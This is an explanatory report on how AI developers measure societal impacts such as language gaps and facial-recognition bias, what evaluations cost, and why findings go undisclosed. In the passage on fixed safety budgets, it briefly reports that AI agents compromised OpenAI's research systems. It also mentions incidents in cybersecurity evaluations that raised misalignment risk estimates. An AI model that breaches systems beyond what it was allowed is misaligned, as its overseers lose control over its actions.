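# What AI Developers Need to Measure Societal Impacts and Risks, and Why They Hesitate to Disclose Deficiencies

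## Measuring impact, finding deficiencies and disclosing them

The companies and research groups that develop AI systems, such as chatbots, image generators and face-matching software, test them before release. Afterwards, they hold records of use, complaints and failures that few outsiders see. Much of what regulators, customers and researchers know about the social effects of AI therefore depends on what developers choose to measure and publish. Measurement takes money and staff, and publishing the results can drive away customers, prompt lawsuits or help rivals catch up. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a developer never measured an effect, measured it badly, or measured it well and kept the result to itself.

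### From a finding to a disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a system card, which describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The card included, for the first time, an evaluation of the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Anthropic had run the test before release. A developer in this position knows that some users will get worse answers than others and has to decide what to do about it.

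A developer must first decide how to measure the gap between a model's performance in English and in other languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of its customer documentation, gives figures for newer models on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its own English score. The smaller Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0% in Yoruba, though it reaches 98.1% in Spanish, so the size of the gap depends on which model a customer buys. Because each figure is a ratio to the same model's English score, a reader cannot tell how many Yoruba questions either model gets wrong. All the scores also come from runs at the highest effort setting, and the gap may differ for customers who pay for less computation.

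A test first written in English can also miss local knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Many people also write to chatbots in a language other than their own. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people in Africa, Asia and Oceania use English with AI more than estimates of their English competence would suggest. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models that anyone can download on 190,911 variants of real writing prompts. The models did not copy misspellings into their answers, but they mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetoric, and the quality of answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. Scores by language would not show how well a model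 serves a Yoruba speaker who asks for help in hesitant English.

A developer that finds a deficiency can gather more text and retrain, steer customers towards a larger model, release with a warning, or decide that average performance is good enough. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, chose the last option with an online passport photo check. According to the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*, the ministry knew from its own research that people with very light or very dark skin struggled to provide an acceptable picture, but it judged overall performance sufficient and launched the check.

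Fixing a deficiency can also take away something users want. The clearest record of this comes from British policing, though it involves public bodies rather than an AI company. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey cite documents showing that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face-search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher confidence threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the higher threshold lasted about a month.

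Senior officers knew of the recorded finding, but the public learned of the bias more than a year later, when the Home Office published further tests. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before it responded. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

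Some developers publish the deficiencies they find. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested its voice model with 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries and reported that it performed "marginally but not significantly worse" than with OpenAI's own system voices. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the standing instructions of its chat service had largely dealt with the issues it found. Small gaps and mostly repaired faults are fairly comfortable to publish, so a large fault that a developer cannot yet fix is a harder test of its candour.

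### What a model test can and cannot reach

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring seven things in any generative model, including unequal performance. The list came out of workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. These are base-level evaluations, which cover a model's own properties and how its developer made it, without reference to a particular deployment.

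| Category | What evaluators measure | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Harmful associations and stereotypes in the model or its output | Social categories vary between cultures, and many tests compare only two groups |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, violent or sexual material, offence within a given culture | No common standard; automatic scorers flag harmless identity terms and miss coded abuse |
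| Disparate performance | Quality of results by language, accent or social group | Combinations of groups multiply, and small groups supply little data |
| Environmental costs | Energy use, hardware and carbon emissions | No agreement on what belongs in the total |
| Privacy and data protection | Memorised training text, leaks and guesses about personal details | Confirming a leak may require access to the private record |
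| Financial costs | Spending on data, computing, hosting and labour | Indirect costs and hidden labour are hard to trace |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, exposure to traumatic material, psychological support | Outsourcing and thin documentation |

The categories overlap. Models break text into small units called tokens, and many services charge by the token. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the same message can require more tokens in a language the model has seen little of. A customer working in such a language may pay more and get a worse answer.

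Society-level evaluation measures what happens to people, jobs and institutions once a system is in use. Solaiman and colleagues group these effects under trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment. Measuring them has little in common with running a benchmark. A score on programming problems shows how often a model writes working code. Finding out whether employers hire fewer junior programmers as a result requires following hiring over time and comparing firms that adopted the system with firms that did not. Similarly, the Yoruba figure describes only a model, so a claim about inequality would need evidence on what Yoruba speakers lose at school or at work.

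Some of these effects do not exist before release, so earlier tests cannot measure them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of trust, which may grow when a person's friends and colleagues all use the same system. OpenAI met this limit in early testing of GPT-4o, when it saw users address the model in terms that suggested attachment, such as "This is our last day together". The company considered these instances benign but wrote that defining the risk would take more varied users, longer periods and independent studies. Even so, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most focused on the model and left out the context of its use.

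Outsiders can do much of the base-level work, as Zhou and colleagues did, because anyone with access to a model can question it and score the replies. But *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only developers can report with authority on the sources of training data, content moderation labour, costs and infrastructure. Questioning a model will not reveal, for example, how many people labelled the data, in which countries, or on what terms. When a system runs on the developer's own servers, the developer is also best placed to measure usage, such as how many Yoruba speakers use the system and what they ask for. Developers do not have all the relevant information, however. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some computing suppliers will not disclose even the postcode of a data centre, which makes environmental impact harder to estimate.

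### Flaws, incidents and adverse impact findings

A deficiency is any property or finding that counts against a system. The word covers three different things, which face-matching software illustrates well.

A flaw is a repeatable defect, whether or not it has hurt anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) defines it more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. One example is the higher rate of false matches for Black faces, which a laboratory can reproduce.

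An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, says that police detained him for 30 minutes after live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified him. Incidents go unrecorded unless somebody notices and reports them. Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. Companies that log incidents can use them to revise their own risk estimates. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

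An adverse impact finding is a result about people or institutions. A study might find, for example, that residents had stopped reporting crimes because they distrusted police cameras. Such findings are easy to lose because they need not involve a malfunction, since a perfectly accurate camera might have the same effect, and no single event would show the problem. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI problems and found that many accept only certain kinds, such as security vulnerabilities or incidents. A slow decline in trust is hard to report on a form that asks for steps to reproduce a fault.

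### Who hears about a deficiency

Disclosure means telling someone outside the company, so even a frank internal report does not count. A developer can disclose a deficiency by informing a regulator in confidence, sharing the finding with other companies, notifying the people affected, or publishing it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that who receives information should depend on what it contains. Details of how a company trains and deploys its models would go only to government. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports of their own. Other developers could receive an anonymous version, while government would know which company submitted it.

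Actual commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy half marks for information sharing because it relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". Sharing between companies matters most for flaws that affect many models at once. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of such flaws do not pass them on by default, so whoever discovers a flaw has to notify each company separately.

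### Reputational, legal and competitive pressure

When a deficiency becomes known, the damage to a company's reputation can lead customers to leave, staff to resign, or the public to stop believing the company's other statements. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies omit environmental reporting because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The same fear can also encourage testing, though selectively. Another interviewee said that businesses concentrate on toxic output because they see it as a danger to their reputation, and that they see unequal performance as less of a danger.

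Legal pressure arises because a written finding can become evidence or prompt an inquiry. If a patient relies on a wrong answer in Yoruba and sues, a memo showing that the company knew about the system's weakness in Yoruba would help the patient's case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, reports that in cyber insurance companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and it extends the point to AI by analogy. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Those developers would then not know about the deficiencies, and a later search of their files would find no record of them. Reporting laws can increase this legal exposure or protect companies from it.

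Developers face competitive pressure because fixing or disclosing deficiencies can help their rivals. If a company delays a release to close a language gap, its rivals gain time. An incident log may give them information about its product and customers, and their sales staff can quote a published table of weak scores. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hold back without some assurance that competitors will report as well. If competitors don't report, a company that searches thoroughly for faults may appear to have more of them than its rivals do.

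Companies acknowledge all of these dangers in public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes a corporate filing in which a company warns investors that AI could bring "competitive harm, regulatory action, legal liability" and damage to its brand. This warning is not an admission that the company has ever withheld a finding to avoid such harm.

The pressures also differ by audience. A confidential report to a regulator may start an inquiry but should drive away few customers. Telling other companies carries mainly a competitive risk, and publication exposes a developer to all the pressures at once. Even an internal memo carries legal risk, since a court can order the company to produce it. The audience a company avoids is therefore a clue to its motive. A company that reports confidentially to a regulator and publishes nothing probably fears its customers or rivals more than the regulator. If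 a company's lawyers discourage written findings, it is more likely to fear the courts.

### What would show that a pressure deters disclosure

A missing report is not enough to show that a developer was deterred from disclosing a deficiency. The developer may have lacked the staff, a workable method or any interest in the question, or it may have had a good reason for silence, such as details that would help an attacker. To show deterrence, a researcher has to establish that the developer had the finding, withheld it from a particular audience, and would have disclosed it under weaker pressure.

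Dated internal documents can establish whether a company knew about a deficiency and whom it told, but they often do not reveal its motive. In the police case, the records do not explain why nobody told the ICO, although they show that the higher threshold was dropped because forces had complained about lost leads.

Changes in the pressure on companies give better evidence of their motives. If a new law protects companies that report, and disclosure then rises among the companies it covers but not among similar ones elsewhere, fear of liability was probably holding them back. It is also informative when a company stops publishing a figure, because the company evidently had a way to measure it. Reuel and colleagues found this pattern in environmental reporting, although rising costs or changed priorities could also explain it.

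Each kind of research provides different evidence. Cost records show whether a developer could have afforded the measurement. Interviews and insider accounts can reveal motives, though people may flatter an employer or settle a score. Economists model when a developer benefits from staying silent, given what customers and rivals believe. Audits of system cards and securities filings show what is missing, and *Whose Risks Count?* does this by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures. Case reports can trace a failure from its discovery inside a company to the day it became public. Studies of customers, share prices and safety after disclosure can test whether the feared losses follow, and experience with reporting rules shows how far companies change their behaviour when the law changes.

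## What measurement costs in money, computing and staff

The cost of testing an AI system ranges from less than the price of a meal to more than a million dollars. It depends mainly on how long the system has to work, how many people the study needs and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Base-level tests, which need only the model and a way to score it, are usually the cheapest. Society-level studies cost more and take longer because they need people.

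### Running a model through its tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmarks of short questions cost little to run. Testing agents, which are systems that read files, run commands and revise their work over many steps, takes far more computing because the model usually rereads all its earlier work at each step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance work, about 97% of the text the models processed was reread in this way. Even so, running forty tasks five times each would cost about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8 and less than $3 with models that anyone can download.

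Evaluation costs rise quickly with harder tasks and more models. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. *AutoformBench* (2026), in which models rewrite advanced mathematics for a proof checker, cost $125,606 for 3,069 runs. A developer has to pay for many failed runs to find the limits of its system. In *AutoformBench*, failed runs took 62% of the money, and more than half of the total went on tasks that at most one model solved.

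Spending more does not guarantee a better result. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on Earth science and natural hazards, the cost ranged from $43 to $3,272 depending on the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on the same web-browsing tasks. One cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while the other cost $171 and got 42%.

Repeating a test is expensive but often necessary. Hugging Face cites an agent that scored 60% on a single run of a test but 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running Kapoor and colleagues' entire leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Developers also retest a model while building it. A single pass over one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a development cycle may include dozens of passes.

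Researchers have found ways to reduce some of these costs. Hugging Face reports that evaluators can cut the computing for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions account for most of the differences. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Some tests can't be reduced this way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes one-off projects that would be too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, including an Anthropic experiment in which AI built a C compiler for about $20,000. Other tests need scarce materials. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000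 each.

Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so a leading developer could afford almost any of these tests. When such a company leaves out an ordinary benchmark, cost is an unconvincing explanation. A university group or a small developer may not be able to afford the tests. Interviews with 16 experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) had identified time, cost and labour as obstacles to evaluation before agent tests became common.

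### Paying people to provide a comparison

A model's score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how well people do on the same tasks. Measuring these human baselines requires qualified people, and some of their attempts will be unusable. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, drew on about 460 attempts by software and security professionals at one collection of tasks. It kept 286 after removing attempts that failed, broke the rules or involved tasks outside the study. Its baselines from all collections totalled 2,529 hours of work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR (2026) later used to value expert labour, that time would be worth about $380,000.

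Pay rates vary with the skill involved. *ABC-Bench* (2026) paid biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience $200 for each task they finished within a five-hour limit. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to compare with AI models on eight research problems, and paid each expert to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Each problem took about 30 hours to design and build. The computing was probably a large expense too. Twenty models made six attempts at nearly every problem, with up to 40 hours on an advanced chip for each attempt. That is at most 38,400 chip-hours, or $96,000 at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour.

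Randomised trials are more expensive because they measure what people can do with a system's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

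The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior authors. That is about $12,400 per participant, although most costs were fixed and adding another model would have been cheap. METR argues that the price was reasonable, since one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million and another an estimated $0.4 million. It considers a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can run a trial day to day, a greater obstacle than a lack of money.

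Even at that price, the trial could not settle the question. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial with 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as this one had.

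The result was still useful to people who estimate risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's estimates. But four new frontier models came out while the trial ran, and METR says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. At the first trial's price, that would cost $3.8 million a year for one kind of risk.

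A cheaper study can measure a somewhat different skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 10 and 47 beginners on tasks done entirely on computers. Beginners with AI did better than those with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because explaining a procedure on a screen and carrying it out by hand are different skills. A developer that ran only the cheaper study might overestimate what beginners could do in a laboratory.

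### Studying work and everyday use

Measuring effects on work is also difficult because somebody has to work without the system. METR's note on the value of AI research labour says that accurately estimating by experiment how much AI speeds researchers up is very hard. Asking researchers is cheaper, but their answers vary. METR cites self-reports of a fourfold improvement from Anthropic and a twofold improvement from its own work, and says both sources urge caution.

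Such experiments need many more people when the effect is small. Suppose the standard deviation of workers' output is half the average. Detecting a 20% change in average output would take about 100 people in each group, while detecting a 5% change would take nearly 1,600. If researchers had to pay everyone in the larger study for one week at $150 an hour, wages alone would cost about $19 million. An employer that already pays the wages and records output could supply the same evidence for little more than the cost of analysis. Access to workplaces may therefore matter more than the research budget, particularly for long-term questions such as hiring.

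Developers' own usage records are a cheaper source of evidence. To protect privacy, an automated system can summarise conversations without personal details, group similar summaries and show analysts only groups large enough to hide individuals. Anthropic's Clio works roughly this way. To process 100,000 conversations averaging 2,000 tokens each, a model would have to read 200 million tokens. At the prices Hugging Face gives, that would cost $20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $3,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. The larger expenses would be engineers, privacy reviews and people to check the summaries.

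Rare problems cost more to measure. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a particular kind of bad advice, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten examples. Finding 2,200 would mean reading 22 million conversations, at a cost of between $4,400 and $660,000. The developer would then know what the system told people, but would still have to contact them to learn whether they followed the advice and what happened.

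### Comparing error rates across ten groups

Unequal performance sounds like one of the easier effects to measure, and it makes a good example of how costs build up. Suppose a chatbot makes errors in 5% of its answers to one group of users and 7% of its answers to another. The developer wants 80% power to detect this gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap at all. The standard formula gives the number of responses it needs from each group:

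n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

The first bracket reflects how sure the developer wants to be, and the second measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap takes a very large number of responses. If the error rates were 5% and 6%, the developer would need about 8,200 responses per group.

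With ten groups, the developer needs about 22,000 responses. Two people should grade each one, since graders disagree. At five minutes per grader, a modest allowance for an answer about medicine or law, the grading takes about 3,700 hours, or roughly two person-years. Experienced American recruiters earned $25 to $50 an hour as graders for *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025). At those rates the work would cost between $92,000 and $184,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour for experts, it would cost about $550,000.

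| What the developer compares | Responses | Grading hours | Cost at $25 to $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one language, one model version | 4,400 | 740 | $18,000 to $37,000 |
| Ten groups | 22,000 | 3,700 | $92,000 to $184,000 |
| Ten groups in each of five languages | 110,000 | 18,400 | $460,000 to $920,000 |
| The same for four model versions | 440,000 | 74,000 | $1.8 million to $3.7 million |
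| The same, repeated three times over a year | 1.3 million | 221,000 | $5.5 million to $11 million |

The testing in the last row would take about 120 people a full year, and no sensible developer would do all of it. A developer could test the main languages first, compare only the groups where it had reason to expect a problem, or retest a new version only where something had changed. These choices save money, but they also limit which users' problems the developer can find.

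The figures in the table are low because they don't account for the number of comparisons. Ten groups can be paired in 45 ways, so even if the chatbot served all of them equally well, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three apparent gaps. The simplest correction raises the requirement to about 4,700 responses per group, which more than doubles the grading. The developer also has to find ten groups of users, write realistic questions with them and pay someone to analyse the results.

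### The size of measurement teams

Developers publish much less about the people who do this work than about its results. The Verge counted nine people on Anthropic's societal impacts team in December 2025, when the company employed more than 2,000. Nine people working on nothing else could not finish the grading in the table's third row within a year. Other Anthropic teams also do measurement work, testing its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe many tests in their system cards but don't give the staff or budget for them, so outsiders cannot compare the three companies' efforts.

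Details about individual tests are also often missing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 61 published descriptions of how evaluators ran benchmarks and found that 93% gave no cost limit and 69% gave no token limit. Some of those evaluators may have set no limit, but readers cannot tell from the descriptions whether a test was cheap or thorough.

Governments have disclosed more about their spending. Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024. The British institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its staff as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

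Independent groups tend to be specialised. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, Transluce examines the inner workings of models and SecureBio assesses biological risks. The main private organisations doing such work are all in the United States and Britain. None of the three specialises in jobs, inequality or the effects of long-term use, so a developer that wanted an outside view of these would have to look elsewhere.

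Research budgets give a sense of scale. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher by coding-agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. A November post under the same title put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. These figures are list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

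At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's AI use comes to about $550,000 over 230 working days. A year's use by three or four of these researchers would be worth as much as the whole biology trial. Comparing ten groups once, with graders at $25 to $50 an hour, would cost as much as 38 to 77 days of one researcher's use. These comparisons make it hard to argue that a company of OpenAI's size could not afford such studies. They do not show that it spends too little on measurement, because OpenAI does not say how much of its researchers' AI use goes on tests.

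### Who pays for evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), the most direct study of this question, traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% (about 350) were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to test. A small set of charities, companies and governments provided the funding, which was more concentrated than chance would produce.

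The study could include only the relationships that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so the real network may look different. Counting evaluations also doesn't measure their size, so a developer would add one to the total whether it paid for a long trial or an afternoon of benchmarking.

Dependence on a few funders makes outside work fragile. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in a personal newsletter, uses tax filings to show that the annual revenue of Redwood Research, an independent safety laboratory, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Charities often receive several years' funding at once, so their income can be uneven, and the fall does not mean that Redwood was close to collapse. The laboratory drew on its savings to cover its 2024 spending of $2.9 million, which is about what the AI use of five median OpenAI researchers is worth in a year.

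Developers can influence outside evaluators without paying them, because they control access to unreleased models. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that several groups may share one connection with a usage limit. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that developers set the terms whether or not they pay for the work.

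Researchers can limit a funder's influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, helped pay for the biology trial. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on the design but kept the final say. However, a Forum representative sat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Epoch AI, a research group, discloses its industry sponsors, charges them at least as much as commercial consultants would, and spends the profits on public research. It also invests some of its money in AI and chip companies, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it studies.

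Other proposals would make evaluators financially independent of the individual companies they assess. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public institutes with their own budgets, independent governance and better pay for expert evaluators. A pooled fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, and a public institute on the government of the day. Either could pay for measurement that no single developer wants to fund, such as a study of how several chatbots together affect hiring.

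### Reserving a share of research spending

Another approach is to fix in advance the share of resources that developers devote to safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. OpenAI had made a narrower pledge in July 2023, to dedicate over four years 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI.

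Even a small share would pay for a lot of measurement. If 100 researchers each used $2,400 of AI a day, one per cent of their yearly use would be worth about $550,000 at list prices, enough for three rounds of the ten-group comparison at the higher grading rate. A third would be worth about $18 million, enough for nearly ten trials like the one in biology. But "safety" covers much more than measurement, and a company could spend a third of its budget on security and on methods for controlling its models without ever studying how its products affect schools or employment.

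It also matters whether the company reserves money or computing, because computing can run benchmarks and models that read usage records but cannot pay participants or run a laboratory. In METR's tests of AI agents on a research problem, experiments on computer chips made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, whereas the biology trial's main constraint was staff. A company that reserved only computing would probably run more base-level tests but no additional society-level studies.

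A fixed share is fairly easy to game, for example by relabelling work. OpenAI reported that most of the computing it used on its Astra model between 20 July and 6 August went on testing security and safety improvements, after AI agents had compromised its research systems. That work clearly served safety, but it also allowed the company to resume normal research, so an accountant could reasonably classify it as either. Restricting one kind of computing can also have less effect than it appears to. When OpenAI restricted Astra further in August, the computing used for experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

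OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the computing it had secured by a certain date. If a company made such a pledge and its computing then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. A company could inflate its reported spending by choosing which activities count as research or by valuing idle chips at full price. Since one agent can cost nine times as much as another for nearly the same result, a developer could also meet a spending target by testing wastefully.

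A better rule would specify the measurements as well as the budget. A developer might promise to measure error rates for specified groups, with enough responses to detect a gap of a given size, and to report how many people did the grading. Outsiders could check that promise more easily than a budget percentage. But a fixed list of measurements can become outdated, while a budget leaves researchers free to study new problems. A protected budget with a few required measurements would give outsiders something to check and still leave researchers some of that freedom.

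### Whether automation lowers the bill

AI has already made some measurement much cheaper. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the best model designed experiments better than the human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Models can also write test questions, grade answers and search logs for cheating. But *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that running evaluations can take up 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on language models in its products, partly because one model has to check each step of another's work.

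In the ten-group comparison, automatic grading could distort the error rates and make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of real errors and wrongly marks 5% of good answers as errors. True error rates of 5% and 7% would then appear as 8.75% and 10.25%. The developer would need about 6,000 responses per group to detect this smaller gap, but extra responses cost little when nobody has to read them.

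A grader that treats groups differently is a much bigger problem. If it wrongly marked 5% of good answers as errors for one group and 7% for another, the results would show a gap of almost two points even if the chatbot served both groups equally well. This could easily happen with users who write in an unfamiliar dialect. People would have to check the grader's work for each group. Checking 500 answers per group, with two people on each answer, would take about 830 hours, but the margin of error on the difference between two groups' false-alarm rates would still be almost three points, which is wider than the gap the developer is trying to find. Measuring small differences between groups would therefore still require much of the human grading.

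Automation helps least with studies of people. Software can schedule laboratory sessions and analyse the results, which might relieve some of the staff shortages that METR describes. It cannot shorten eight weeks of laboratory work or show in advance whether a company will hire fewer trainees next year. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model offered savings, but they still needed 24 human experts to find out how good it was.

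## What company researchers say they need, and the commitments that protect their work

Large developers could afford most of the studies described so far, yet many of those studies never happen or never become public. Professional evaluators can explain some of the reasons. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten of them remotely in September and October 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two for universities and one for a civil society group. In these semi-structured interviews, the interviewers worked from a shared list of questions but could follow up on the answers.

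### Why evaluations go undone

The company employees described evaluation mainly as a way to sell products or satisfy regulators. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another described similar motives more favourably, saying that companies test to comply with rules and reduce risk, so that they can decide how much risk to accept. On either account, companies are unlikely to measure effects that no customer or regulator asks about. A Nigerian bank might ask how well a chatbot handles Yoruba before buying it, but few customers would ask what the developer paid the people who labelled its data. One interviewee said the treatment of those workers was "of the highest importance" and that people typically overlook it.

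A company may also avoid a subject because the government of the day dislikes it, even when no law discourages the research. The employee who mentioned business metrics said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another employee called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies leave out of their reports, but a third thought that any environmental damage from generative AI would be "one of the most important things we should know".

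Other gaps have more ordinary causes. One company evaluator said that most kinds of social impact have no meaningful tests and that designing new ones is "incredibly time consuming". An academic said the same of bias, which depends so heavily on context that a general test is hard to write. A nonprofit interviewee blamed a lack of research staff. None of the company employees quoted in the paper blamed a lack of money, which fits the cost figures for large developers.

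To address these complaints, the interviewees asked for better evaluation frameworks, automated tools and reporting templates, though some warned that a template would have to be practical. A nonprofit interviewee doubted that any organisation could solve the problem alone and thought better reporting would require common standards and, eventually, legislation. One academic wanted governments to take technical advice from people outside the companies so that the industry would not write its own rules.

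A lack of methods and staff explains why a company does not measure something. The remark about bias is harder to interpret, because a company can downplay a subject by running fewer tests or publishing fewer results. The environmental example most clearly suggests nondisclosure rather than a failure to measure, since developers had published such figures before.

Ten interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Reuel and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts and then through introductions from those people. Seven of the ten worked in the United States, and the others were in Canada, France and Britain. Even if the five company employees had been a random sample, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing a practice that affects a fifth of companies (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some answers may also echo the interviewers' prompts, because people saw charts of the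 reporting trends before being asked to explain them, and the interview guide gave legal risk and harm to reputation as examples of barriers.

It is also unclear how much the interviewees knew firsthand. The employee who spoke about environmental reporting described what "companies" do, which could mean an employer, its rivals or the industry's reputation. The interview guide included a question about whether an organisation had run evaluations that it did not report, and why, but no interviewee identifies such an evaluation in the answers that Reuel and colleagues quote. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why companies choose some tests over others than of whether they suppressed particular findings.

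### Older studies of the same kind of work

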